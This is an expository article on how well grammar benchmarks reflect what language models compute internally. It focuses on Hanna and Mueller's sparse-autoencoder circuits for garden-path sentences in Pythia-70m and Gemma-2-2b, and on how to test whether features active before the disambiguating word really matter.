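# Early-firing spurious features in language models and the limits of syntactic benchmark scores

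## What grammar tests measure and what happens inside the model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. For about a decade, linguists and computer scientists have tested how much grammar these models learn from text alone, mostly by checking whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Even small models now favour the grammatical sentence most of the time, but the score does not show how they arrive at the choice. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) examined the internal features of two small open models, Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b, as they processed ambiguous sentences. Some of the features that influenced the models' choices tracked subjects, objects and clause boundaries. But many influential features were active on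 words that came before anything relevant to the choice.

That finding draws on two fields that use different terms. Grammar testing borrows its methods from experiments on human readers, while mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what a neural network's internal activity does.

### Predicting the next word

A typical language model reads a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are whole words or fragments of words. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, gives the example "The capital of France is", after which a model with enough training gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Tokyo". A model that predicts each token from the tokens before it is called autoregressive.

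Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each word, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to these numbers. Attention passes information from one word to another, and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that attention at a given position draws only on that position and earlier ones.

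In the phrase "The keys to the cabinet", the model's activity at "keys" depends only on "The keys". Before the first layer, the numbers at "keys" encode that word and its place in the text. The first layer can add information from "The". The second can add more from "The" and "keys", but neither position contains information from later words such as "cabinet". The same is true at every layer above.

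Only the last position therefore has access to the entire input. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses this fact to locate the next-word prediction there. If two sentences open with the same words, the model's activity over the shared opening is the same in both, whatever comes afterwards. Activity at a word can reflect what usually follows such an opening, but not what follows in this particular sentence. Masked models such as BERT fill in a blank using the words on both sides, so the timing of their activity does not support the same inference, and Hanna and Mueller excluded them for that reason.

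### Testing grammar with pairs of sentences

A targeted syntactic evaluation checks whether a model gives the grammatical option a higher probability in sentences built around one grammatical rule. In a well-known example, *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) tested an older kind of network on openings such as "The keys to the cabinet". The next word should be "are", not "is", because an English present-tense verb agrees with the head of its subject, here "keys". The noun next to the verb, "cabinet", has the opposite number, and the paper calls such a noun an attractor. The attractor exposes a program that makes every verb agree with the most recent noun, because that program would choose "is". A program that uses the first noun instead would still choose "are", so detecting it takes a sentence like "The bankers knew the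 officer smiles", which *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) included in its test.

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in what decides whether they are grammatical, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is" in place of "are". Marvin and Linzen generated about 350,000 pairs from templates. They wanted to supplement perplexity, the usual overall measure of how well a model predicts unseen text, because a model can do well on it through common word combinations and meaning, with little help from syntax. Most sentences are grammatically simple, and nearby words provide most of the information needed to predict the next word. Their test requires only that the model give the ungrammatical sentence a lower probability than the grammatical one, not a probability of zero.

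Researchers usually express these probabilities as surprisal, which is high for improbable words:

$$S(w_i) = -\log_2 P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words. In the "keys" pair, the first five words are identical and contribute the same amount to both totals, so any difference must arise at the verb or after it. Researchers can therefore often compare only the probabilities of "are" and "is".

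This shortcut fails when the sentences differ before the word that makes one of them ungrammatical. In Marvin and Linzen's pair "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here", the sentences differ at the first word, but "most" is not an error until "ever" appears, so the comparison has to cover the complete sentences.

Probability is not the same thing as grammaticality, and some linguists doubt that one can stand in for the other at all. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, defend the practice with a simple account of where text comes from. A writer has a message *m* in mind and then words it either correctly (*g* = 1) or with an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a string *s* sums over these possibilities:

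$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

A grammatical sentence can therefore be less probable than an ungrammatical one if its message is unlikely. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, assigns higher surprisal to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth mostly write about one moon. In a good minimal pair, both sentences convey nearly the same message, so the message's probability, *P(m)*, largely cancels out and the remaining difference reflects the error.

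Critics such as Leivada and colleagues object that people can judge a sentence on its own, and that a model with real grammatical knowledge should show a probability threshold between grammatical sentences and ungrammatical ones. The account above gives no reason to expect a threshold, because messages differ so much in probability, and its predictions held up on 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs. Asking a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical also tests whether it can interpret the word "grammatical" and answer questions, so a wrong answer need not show a gap in its grammar. The defence of minimal pairs depends on how well the sentences are matched, because if the two suggest different messages, the score mixes grammar with world knowledge.

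The standard collection of such pairs is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built it from templates and a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. It has 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs, grouped into 12 phenomena. Some concern word form, such as agreement between subject and verb or between "that" and "chair". Others concern the structure of the whole sentence, such as which noun "himself" can refer to, or where a question word may move from ("Which bikes is John fixing?" against "Which is John fixing bikes?"). A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing earns 50%. Majority votes among human raters matched the intended answers 96.4% of the time, and individual raters matched them 88.6%. The best model of 2019, GPT-2, scored 81.5%.

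*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes BLiMP's templates for low structural diversity and implausible content. Warstadt and colleagues had already responded to the concern about implausible content, arguing that a sentence such as "Sam ran around some glaciers" is equally odd in its grammatical and ungrammatical versions, so the oddity cancels out. Their response does not address the lack of diversity, which may let a model succeed with a rule that fits the template and little else.

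The method is still widely used. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) scores its models on BLiMP, and *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes probability comparison as the most common way to test for grammaticality.

### Garden-path sentences

A garden-path sentence begins in a way that suggests one structure, but later words require another. People slow down when they reach the word that forces the change. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen, 2022) uses reading times from 2,000 native English speakers for sentences such as "Because the suspect changed the file deserved further investigation". Readers tend to take "the file" as the thing changed, until "deserved" rules that out. A comma after "changed" removes the ambiguity,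 so the version with the comma serves as a matched control for measuring the delay.

The same comparison works on language models, with surprisal in place of reading time. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) includes garden paths in a larger set of grammar tests. A model passes an item if each of two earlier cues to the right structure lowers the surprisal at the critical word on its own, and if a cue helps less when the other is already present.

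Hanna and Mueller adapted Arehalli and colleagues' sentences, cut them off before the ambiguity ends, and changed the verb to make versions with only one reading. Two of the sentence types matter for their feature analysis.

| Type | Opening that fits both readings | Object reading only | Other reading only | Next tokens compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NP/Z | After the politician signed the bill | After the politician rejected the bill | After the politician arrived the bill | comma or "was" |
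| NP/S | The guitarist knew the song | The guitarist wrote the song | The guitarist said the song | full stop or "was" |

In an NP/Z ("noun phrase or zero") sentence, such as "After the politician signed the bill was law", the verb can take an object or go without one. "The bill" can be the object of "signed", in which case a comma and a new clause should follow, or it can be the subject of the main clause. In an NP/S ("noun phrase or sentence") sentence, such as "The guitarist knew the song was too long", "the song" can be the object of "knew" or the subject of an embedded sentence. In both types, the object reading is the garden path.

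Three points in the NP/Z example need to be kept apart.

The first word that bears on the choice between the two structures is "signed", and replacing it with "rejected" or "arrived" settles which one is correct. "After" comes earlier and makes the choice possible, since without it there would be no second clause to wait for, but it is the same in all three versions. Models do use cues like the choice of verb. In *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019) compared "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle" with a version that has "struggled", a verb that takes no object. The garden-path effect was smaller after "struggled" in the two networks with the most training data, both of an older type than the transformer.

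The model makes its prediction at "bill", after receiving the six words up to and including it. Its output there includes the probabilities of a comma and of "was".

The word "was" would rule out the object reading, but it is not in the input. Hanna and Mueller used it only as one of the continuations whose probability they recorded.

A feature that is active on "signed" or "bill" fires before the disambiguating word, but this is not a problem, because the model has already read the verb. A feature's activity on "politician", however, cannot carry information about which verb is coming, since it is identical whether the next word is "signed", "rejected" or "arrived". If a feature active there still affects the choice between the comma and "was", it is an early feature.

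Using two tokens to represent two readings is a simplification. The measure does not count other tokens, such as "is" or "should" after "bill", that would signal the same structure as "was". Hanna and Mueller report that larger sets of tokens did not change the results in early trials.

### Features, interventions and circuits

Single neurons often respond to unrelated things, which makes them hard to use for explaining a model's behavior. Hanna and Mueller cite a BERT neuron that was active on sentences about song meanings, objects in containers and historical dates. Researchers therefore often work with features instead. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that they treat as one unit of information.

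A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that finds candidate features. Its input is the activity **x** of some part of the model at one word, and it computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\right)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

The first line is the encoder. The matrix *W*<sub>e</sub> and the offsets **b** are learned in training, and ReLU turns every negative result into zero. Each entry of **f** is the strength of one feature at that word. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the original activity as a sum of feature directions (the columns of *W*<sub>d</sub>), each weighted by the strength of its feature. Training rewards a close match between **x̂** and **x** but penalises activity in **f**, so most features stay at zero at any given word. The SAEs that Hanna and Mueller used for Pythia-70m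 have 32,768 features each.

People label a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. Feature 8505 in layer 4 of Pythia-70m, for example, is active mainly on object nouns and on nouns in prepositional phrases, so it should be active on "bill" if the model is treating "the bill" as an object. But this activity is only correlated with a noun's role, and a feature can track objects perfectly without influencing the model's prediction of the next word.

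Ablation tests whether a feature influences the output. The researcher sets the feature to zero, or to its average value, runs the rest of the computation, and compares the output before and after. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model gives the comma a probability of 0.30 and "was" a probability of 0.10, a difference of 0.20. Setting the object feature to zero changes the probabilities to 0.22 and 0.14, so the difference shrinks to 0.08. The size of the feature's indirect effect on the difference is 0.12. An exact calculation needs a separate run for every feature, so Hanna and Mueller estimated these effects from gradients, which indicate how strongly the output responds to small changes in each feature.

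Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. One could run the model on "After the politician arrived the bill", record the object feature at "bill", and insert that value into the run on "After the politician signed the bill". If "was" becomes more probable, the feature carries some of the information that distinguishes the two sentences. The same swap at "politician" would change nothing, because the two runs are identical up to and including that word.

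A circuit is a subset of a model's components proposed to explain one behaviour. For the NP/Z sentences, it might contain features in the lower layers that detect particular words, features in the higher layers for objects and clause endings, and the connections between them. To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that the circuit reproduces. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model on the chosen measure.

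### Two separate questions

Minimal pairs test fairly directly whether a model prefers the right form, but a good score does not establish what inside the model causes that preference. Hardy and Padó (2026) examined both questions with the same sentences in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* Their six models, versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 with up to 9 billion parameters, chose the grammatical sentence in 74 to 80% of BLiMP pairs.

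Hardy and Padó then looked for SAE features that might detect grammatical errors, and ablated the best candidates. They used three tests: removing a real detector should make ungrammatical sentences more probable, leave grammatical ones almost unchanged, and affect the ungrammatical ones more. As a control, they removed an equal number of randomly chosen features. Compared with the control, removing the candidates had to raise the probability of ungrammatical sentences more, produce a larger difference between that increase and any increase for grammatical sentences, and have no different effect on grammatical sentences. The candidates usually passed the test on ungrammatical sentences, but most of them also affected grammatical ones. They passed all three tests with statistical significance for only one phenomenon in one model, GPT-2.

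This does not prove that the models lack error detectors. Hardy and Padó acknowledge that their selection method may have missed the right features, that the SAEs may have failed to isolate them, or that the information may be spread over several layers. The models may instead get their answers from more general signals of fluency. The BLiMP scores are compatible with all these explanations.

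## Features active before the relevant words in garden-path sentences

Hanna and Mueller investigated whether language models process an ambiguous opening by tracking its grammatical structure or by using cruder cues. They used 72 sentences, 24 each of the NP/Z, NP/S and MV/RR ("main verb or reduced relative") types. In an MV/RR opening such as "The woman brought the mail", "brought" can be the main verb, or it can begin a shortened relative clause about a woman to whom somebody brought the mail. In the second reading, a main verb such as "was" has to follow.

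They measured a model's reading by the gap between two next-word probabilities:

$$m = P(\text{comma or full stop}) - P(\text{was})$$

The comma applies to NP/Z sentences and the full stop to the other two types. A positive value counts as a preference for the garden-path reading.

### What the models predicted

In Pythia-70m, replacing the ambiguous verb "signed" with one that forces the object reading ("After the politician rejected the bill") raised the probability of the comma and lowered that of "was". A verb that takes no object ("arrived") had the opposite effect. The same pattern appeared in all three structures. With ambiguous verbs, the model favoured the garden-path reading in NP/Z and MV/RR sentences and the other reading in NP/S sentences. Human readers also have less trouble with NP/S than NP/Z sentences. Gemma-2-2b behaved similarly.

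The response to the verb was incomplete. "After the politician arrived the bill" has only one grammatical reading, yet in Pythia-70m the gap shrank to nearly zero without turning in favour of "was". Hanna and Mueller offer two explanations. The first is that writers normally put a comma after "arrived", and the models do favour the right reading when the comma is there. The second is that counting only "was" understates the model's support for that reading. The measure hardly worked for the MV/RR sentences. After openings like "The woman shown the mail", Pythia-70m gave the most probability to "to", which does not settle the reading, so Hanna and Mueller left this structure out of their later analyses.

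### Estimating the effect of each feature

Pythia-70m has a separate SAE for each of several parts of every layer, which makes several hundred thousand candidate features, far too many to switch off one at a time. Attribution patching estimates each effect from a slope instead:

$$\widehat{IE} = a \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here *a* is the feature's activity on the sentence, and the derivative is how much *m* changes when that activity rises slightly. One backward pass through the network, the same computation developers use in training, gives the derivative for every feature at once. Multiplying the derivative by *a* estimates how much of *m* the feature accounts for, assuming the derivative stays constant as the activity falls to zero.

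That assumption often fails. For example, suppose a feature has an activity of 4, and *m* rises by 0.05 per unit of activity up to 2 and then levels off. Switching the feature off would lower *m* by 0.10, but attribution patching would give it a score of zero because the slope at 4 is zero.

Hanna and Mueller therefore used a refinement called attribution patching with integrated gradients (AtP-IG), which samples the slope at several points between the feature's real activity *a* and a baseline *a′*:

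$$\widehat{IE} = (a - a') \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a' + \frac{k}{K}(a - a')}$$

They set the baseline to zero and *K* to 10. The procedure first records the feature's activity on the sentence. It then sets the feature to zero, to a tenth of its recorded activity, to two tenths, and so on up to the full amount. At each step it recomputes *m* and the slope. Finally it averages the slopes and multiplies the result by the feature's total change in activity. For the invented feature, the slope is 0.05 over half the range and zero over the other half, so the average is about 0.025, and multiplying by 4 recovers the correct 0.10. (The printed formula divides eleven slopes by ten, which can inflate a score by up to a tenth but hardly affects the ranking.)

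Under the paper's formula, features that favour the comma should have positive scores, but the published circuits reverse the sign and give positive scores to features that favour "was".

### The circuits

For Pythia-70m, Hanna and Mueller kept every feature with an absolute score above 0.1. For Gemma-2-2b, they raised the threshold to 0.12 to keep the number of features manageable, because they labelled all of them by hand. They had tried using language models as annotators, but the models tended to describe a feature by the words or meanings it responded to and to miss grammatical patterns.

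| Model | Structure | Features in the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | NP/Z | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70m | NP/S | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2b | NP/Z | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2b | NP/S | 179 | 0.07 |

Most of the features in Pythia's circuits are word detectors in the embeddings (the input to the first layer) or the first two layers. Feature 0/8234 (number 8234 in layer 0), for example, is active only on "the". Other low-layer features respond to a class of words, such as nouns or past-tense verbs. Hanna and Mueller point out that "the" should not favor either reading, but the detectors for such words still had some effect on *m*.

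The higher layers contain features that do separate the readings. Feature 4/14907 is active where a subordinate clause could end, judging only by the words so far. One of its top examples begins "Finally, after years of watching youtube videos on that topic, I made". In "After the politician signed the bill", the subordinate clause ends at "bill" on the object reading and at "signed" on the subject reading, so where this feature is active matters to the choice between them. Feature 3/835 responds to the subjects of embedded sentences, which is the role "the song" plays in "The guitarist knew the song was too long". As expected, the scores of the object detectors favoured the garden-path reading, and those of the subject detectors worked against it.

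Another group of features had no clear interpretation. Some seemed to be active at random, others were active on almost all text, and their effects were inconsistent in direction. Hanna and Mueller left them out of the analysis, so the labelled features make the circuits look tidier than the full lists would.

To check how much of the behaviour these lists capture, they computed faithfulness:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{m(C,x) - m(\varnothing,x)}{m(M,x) - m(\varnothing,x)}\right]$$

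*M* is the full model, *C* is the model with only the circuit's features on, and ∅ is the model with every feature off. For this calculation, *m* is a difference in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Suppose the difference is 0.2 with every feature off and 1.2 in the full model. A circuit that gives a difference of 0.4 recovers 0.2 of the 1.0 that the features contribute, so its faithfulness is 0.20. For a faithfulness of 3.48, a circuit would have to give a difference of 3.68, about three times that of the full model.

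Pythia's NP/Z circuit overshoots in this way, probably because it lacks many features that favour the garden-path reading and would counteract the others. The remaining three circuits recover less than a quarter of the behaviour. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia-70m and more than a thousand in Gemma-2-2b, too many to label by hand. The figures are also somewhat too high, because the calculation used the sentences from which Hanna and Mueller had derived the circuits and left every feature in Pythia's embeddings and layer 0, and in Gemma's layers 0 to 2, switched on whether or not it belonged to the circuit. Hanna and Mueller claim to have found only some of the most influential parts of the mechanism. A statement about "many" influential features therefore refers to features above a chosen threshold, in circuits that match the models poorly.

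### Reversing the preferred reading

AtP-IG scores are estimates, and each feature label is one person's reading of a few dozen passages. Hanna and Mueller tested both by changing the features directly. In Pythia-70m's NP/Z sentences, they set the subject detectors to 2.0 and the object detectors to zero at the final noun ("bill"). They also set the detectors for clause endings to 2.0 at the verb and to zero at the noun, as if the first clause had ended at "signed". The model's preference flipped from the comma to "was". For NP/S sentences they did the reverse, turning up the object detectors and turning off both the subject detectors and the features that respond to verbs that introduce an embedded sentence. The preference flipped from "was" to the full stop. Changing an equal number of randomly chosen features had no such effect.

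They then repeated the experiment on a much larger benchmark, with 7,952 NP/Z sentences and 7,948 NP/S sentences. The same features, which they had found with 24 sentences per structure, again reversed the preferences. The original sentences make up only a tiny part of the larger set. This is the strongest result in the study, and it favours a grammatical explanation because it shows that Pythia-70m has features that act like subject and object detectors across thousands of sentences.

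For Gemma-2-2b, Hanna and Mueller used a setting of 100 because activations in its SAEs are much higher. The NP/Z preference reversed here too. In the NP/S sentences, the probability of the full stop rose from 0.000005 to 0.004, while that of "was" fell to one in a billion. The preference technically reversed, but the two tokens together had less than half a percent of the probability. Hanna and Mueller acknowledge that other continuations had probably become more likely than either. The intervention suppressed "was", but it is much less clear that it made the model treat "the song" as an object.

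All these interventions changed syntactic features at the verb, the final noun or both. Hanna and Mueller did not run a matching experiment on features active earlier in the sentence, so the estimated scores are the only evidence for the influence of early features.

### Questions about the finished sentence

People often keep part of a garden-path reading after the sentence has ruled it out. "The boy fed the chicken smiled" means that somebody fed the chicken to the boy, but many readers answer yes to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" Hanna and Mueller asked the models two such questions about each sentence, one whose correct answer was yes and one whose correct answer was no. Pythia-70m scored exactly 50%, often because it gave the same answer to every question. Gemma-2-2b answered 83.3% correctly for NP/S sentences and 70.9% for NP/Z sentences.

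Gemma seems to answer the questions largely without the subject and object detectors that had shaped its next-word predictions. Hanna and Mueller ran AtP-IG again on the difference between the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and compared the resulting circuits with the earlier ones. Of the features in either circuit, the share found in both was 0% for NP/S and 0.2% for NP/Z. Many of the most influential features for the questions had nothing to do with syntax and simply promoted one answer. Some of those promoting "Yes" were active on phrases such as "Certainly" and "Of course".

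Switching off the ten highest-scoring or ten lowest-scoring features from the earlier circuits usually changed accuracy by only a few points. The largest drop, from 70.9% to 60.4% on NP/Z questions, came from switching off features of the MV/RR circuit. That is a difference of five answers out of 48, from 24 sentences with two questions each.

The circuits provide little evidence that the model worked out the sentences' structure, even though it scored 83.3% on questions about that structure. The search might, however, have missed syntactic features whose effects fell below the threshold.

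### Do many influential features really fire early?

Hanna and Mueller write in their closing discussion that the models use spurious features as well as syntactic ones, despite their high scores on grammar tests. They add that many of the influential features were active on words that came before any grammatical evidence for either reading. The preprint and the version published in April 2025 make this claim in the same words, and neither gives a count, a word position or an example for it. The abstract is worded more cautiously, attributing syntactically irrelevant heuristics to "some" features.

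Hanna and Mueller's simplified diagram of Pythia's NP/Z circuit shows groups of features along "After the politician signed the bill", with the number of features in each group, and their appendices show the full circuits for both models. But they do not add up the features that were active before the verb or report their share of the total effect. They describe the circuits by layer, saying that the lower layers contain mainly "spurious or word-level features" and the upper layers are more sensitive to syntax. A feature in a low layer is not necessarily active early in the sentence. For example, a layer-0 detector for "bill" is active on the last word of the opening, after the verb.

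Feature 0/8234 illustrates the difficulty. It detects "the", and responds to both occurrences in "After the politician signed the bill", one before the verb and one after. It is a good example of an early feature only if its effect comes mostly from the first "the", because the verb has already appeared by the second. A total for the whole sentence would not show which "the" contributed more. Their method could have shown this, since they gave all sentences of a structure the same length in tokens so that they could average a feature's importance at a given position. They also released their code and data, so a count should be possible.

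"After" raises a different problem. It comes before the verb, so an influential feature active on it counts as early, but the word is relevant to what Hanna and Mueller measured. Without it, the opening would be "The politician signed the bill". No second verb could then follow, so "was" would be ungrammatical, and a full stop would be a much more natural continuation than a comma. Both probabilities in *m* therefore depend on the model representing that a subordinate clause has begun. Removing that information could easily change one probability more than the other, which would give the feature a high score even if it had nothing to do with the choice between readings. It would be a mistake to call such a feature spurious, because it carries grammatical information despite being early.

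A feature active on "politician" might likewise mark the noun as the subject of the first clause, which helps determine what roles are left for "the bill". It might also reflect that politicians tend to sign things. Hanna and Mueller cite early activity to support their claim about spurious features, but a feature can activate early without being spurious.

NP/S sentences avoid part of this difficulty. In "The guitarist knew the song", only "The" and "guitarist" come before the verb, and neither introduces a subordinate clause. A count of influential features on those two words would be easier to interpret than any number from the NP/Z circuit, although the subject noun could still contribute in the ways just described.

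The scores also depend on the baseline. Hanna and Mueller note that *a′* does not have to be zero and could come from a contrasting sentence. If it came from "After the politician arrived the bill", *a* and *a′* would be equal at every word before the verb, and every early feature would score exactly zero. With a baseline of zero, AtP-IG estimates which features produce the model's leaning on this particular sentence, and these can include features on "the" or "politician". With the contrasting baseline, it would estimate which features make the model respond differently to "signed" and "arrived". Early features cannot produce that difference by themselves, though they could strengthen or weaken the response to the verb.

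Hanna and Mueller treat word detectors differently in two parts of the paper. In the faithfulness calculation, they leave the lowest layers switched on because a model that cannot register which words have appeared cannot do the task. In the discussion of heuristics, they count the influence of a detector for "the" as a sign that the model uses irrelevant information. Each description may be true of some detectors. But setting such a detector to zero partly hides a word from the model, so we should expect its predictions to change somewhat even if its grammar were perfect.

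So the circuits support the modest claim that features tied to single words affect the choice of continuation in both models, alongside features that track structure. The paper leaves open how many of these single-word features are early, how strong their combined effect is, and how many are spurious. Finding out how many are spurious requires experiments on the features themselves, because the scores alone are not enough.

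### Holding two readings at once

Hanna and Mueller also asked whether the models settle on one reading of an ambiguous opening. In Pythia-70m, features for both readings were active on the same sentences. Their average activity was between 0.27 and 0.41, and on average more than half of the features in each group were on. Since each SAE feature is off for almost all inputs, this is fair evidence that the model represents both readings.

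A second test used probes, small networks that Hanna and Mueller trained to predict the grammatical relation between two words from the model's internal activity. The probes gave more probability to an object relation between "signed" and "bill" in NP/Z sentences and to no relation in NP/S sentences, but they also gave the alternative some probability. They did the same for the excluded reading when the verb allowed only one, which weakens this result.

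Garden-path sentences cause models much less difficulty than they cause people, possibly because models keep several readings available and people keep only one or two. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) draws on reading data in which people took over 300 milliseconds longer to read the critical words of sentences such as "The girl fed the lamb was upset" than in an unambiguous version. GPT-2's surprisal predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds.

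Researchers cannot easily set the number of readings a standard transformer considers, so Timkey and colleagues used recurrent neural network grammars. These models predict the next word together with an explicit parse, a tree showing the structure of the sentence so far. A search procedure keeps the *k* most probable parses after each word and averages their next-word probabilities, weighted by the probability of each parse. Timkey and colleagues trained 20 models and varied *k* from 1 to 1,000.

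Keeping fewer parses increased the predicted delay, which was largest when *k* was small to intermediate. The delay was smallest with only one parse, because the parses were then so poor that the critical word was about equally surprising in the ambiguous and unambiguous versions. No setting predicted delays close to those of human readers. When Timkey and colleagues removed every parse with the correct reading, leaving only the garden path, the predicted effect grew but was still too small by orders of magnitude. They conclude that explaining the human delays requires some mechanism in addition to surprisal, such as a separate process of reanalysis.

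The experiment matters for how to interpret *m*. Even with only the wrong reading available, these grammars gave the disambiguating word more probability than a strict grammar would allow. If transformers do the same, the probability of "was" is only a loose guide to the structure a model has assigned, and a feature could change that probability without changing the reading. The experiment does not measure how many readings Pythia-70m, Gemma-2-2b or any other transformer represents, and researchers also dispute the number for people.

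### Keeping the abandoned reading

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, looked at what happens later in the text. The study covers 24 open models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters, so Pythia-70m is too small to be among them. Each test starts with a complete garden-path sentence such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." A new fragment follows, for instance one about a nurse who washed a baby, and the measure is how strongly the model prefers to make the new noun an object:

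$$L = \log P(\text{While the nurse washed the baby,}) - \log P(\text{While the nurse washed, the baby})$$

The first sentence could affect *L* simply because it lacks a comma or because it contains a verb like "hunted". Ding therefore compared four versions of it:

$$A = (L_{\text{hunted}} - L_{\text{slept}}) - (L_{\text{hunted,}} - L_{\text{slept,}})$$

The sentences in the first bracket have no comma after the verb, and those in the second do. "Slept" cannot take an object. *A* therefore contains only the effect that requires both a missing comma and a verb that can take an object, which together can lead the reader to take "the deer" as the object.

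*A* was positive in all 22 models in this experiment, and clearly so in all but Pythia-160M. It averaged 0.72 in natural-log units, enough to double the odds of the object structure in the new fragment. That is about three quarters of the effect of a sentence in which "the deer" really is the object. The effect was smaller (median 0.36) but still positive in every model on sentences that Ding held back until the analysis was fixed. This check matters because Ding chose the formula for *A* after seeing results from the first two models.

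Ding then used activation patching to locate the source of the effect, replacing the models' activity on "the deer" with activity from the version with a comma, in which "the deer" is a subject from the start. This left 37% of the effect across nine models, and almost none of it in Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Replacing the activity on "ran into the woods" left the effect intact. The models' processing of the later text therefore relied on what they had computed at "the deer", before "ran" ruled out the object reading. A transformer does not revise its activity at earlier words, so the object reading stays available.

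This activity comes before the disambiguating word but after "hunted", the first relevant word, so it is not an example of an early feature. The words up to that point supported reading "the deer" as an object.

In one of Ding's controls, some of the strongest models in the set responded to a cruder cue, a sequence of words that only looks like a verb and its object. The control sentence, "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", contains the string "hunted the deer", but its grammar never allows "the deer" to be the object. It produced only 12% of the effect in the median model, but 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and more than half in two versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

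The models also adapted to the correct structure. Up to 29% of the continuations they wrote after a garden-path sentence were also garden-path sentences without a comma, compared with at most 2.4% after a sentence with a comma.

Ding's patching results show that a model's first analysis of a garden-path sentence can still affect later text. This is compatible with Hanna and Mueller's finding that Gemma-2-2b hardly reused its earlier features when it answered questions, because answering questions and continuing a text seem to use different information. In the ten models that could answer simple control questions, wrong "yes" answers to "Did the man hunt the deer?" were no more common for the sentences that had the larger effect on later text.

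## How to test whether an early feature matters

A direct test of an early feature would switch it off only at the words before the verb and check whether the model's choice of continuation changes. Hanna and Mueller did not run this test. Other studies, most of them on different tasks, together cover its steps, but none ran the full procedure on garden-path sentences.

### The procedure

The researcher starts by marking the first relevant word in every sentence. For matched versions, this is the first word at which versions with different correct answers differ. In the NP/Z sentences it is the verb, so the early positions are "After", "the" and "politician". "After" needs its own label because it carries grammatical information even though it comes before the verb. It is safer to fix these labels before looking at any scores.

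The next step is to align the sentences so that each position plays the same role in all of them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) presents the circuit method that Hanna and Mueller used. The method scores a feature separately at each word. If the sentences follow a template, it averages each of these scores over the sentences. If not, it first adds up the feature's effects over all the words in a sentence, which hides when they occurred. For example, if a detector for "the" has an effect of 0.08 at the first "the" and −0.08 at the second, the sum is zero and the early effect is lost.

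*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) adapts a gradient-based method to score each position separately. To handle sentences of different lengths, it also introduces a schema, which labels the stretches of text that play the same role in different examples. For garden-path sentences, the labels might be conjunction, subject, verb and final noun phrase, so that "the politician" in one sentence lines up with "the very tired politician" in another. The resulting circuits gave a better trade-off between size and faithfulness than those of earlier methods.

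The position-by-position scores are estimates, so they only provide a shortlist. The researcher then ablates the shortlisted features at the early positions only. For feature 0/8234, which detects "the", this means setting it to zero at the first "the" and leaving it unchanged at the second. Features can compensate for one another, so it is worth ablating them together as well as one at a time. If the shortlist comes from Hanna and Mueller's 24 sentences per structure, the test should use new sentences, such as the thousands in the larger benchmark.

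An ablation can replace a feature's activity with zero or with another value, such as its average. When they measure faithfulness, Marks and colleagues use the feature's average activity at that position across the dataset. But if every sentence begins with "After", the activity there is always the same, so the average equals the real value and the ablation changes nothing. Setting the feature to zero removes it. Hanna and Mueller defend using zero for SAE features, arguing that a feature is active only when some part of the model's activity departs from its average.

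Any ablation disturbs the model somewhat, so the result should be compared with the effect of ablating random features. Hanna and Mueller used the same number of random features as their control. But most SAE features are inactive at any given word, and setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing, so ablating a random set can look harmless simply because most of its features were already off. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) chose their random features from those active at the tested position. Switching these off occasionally harmed performance.

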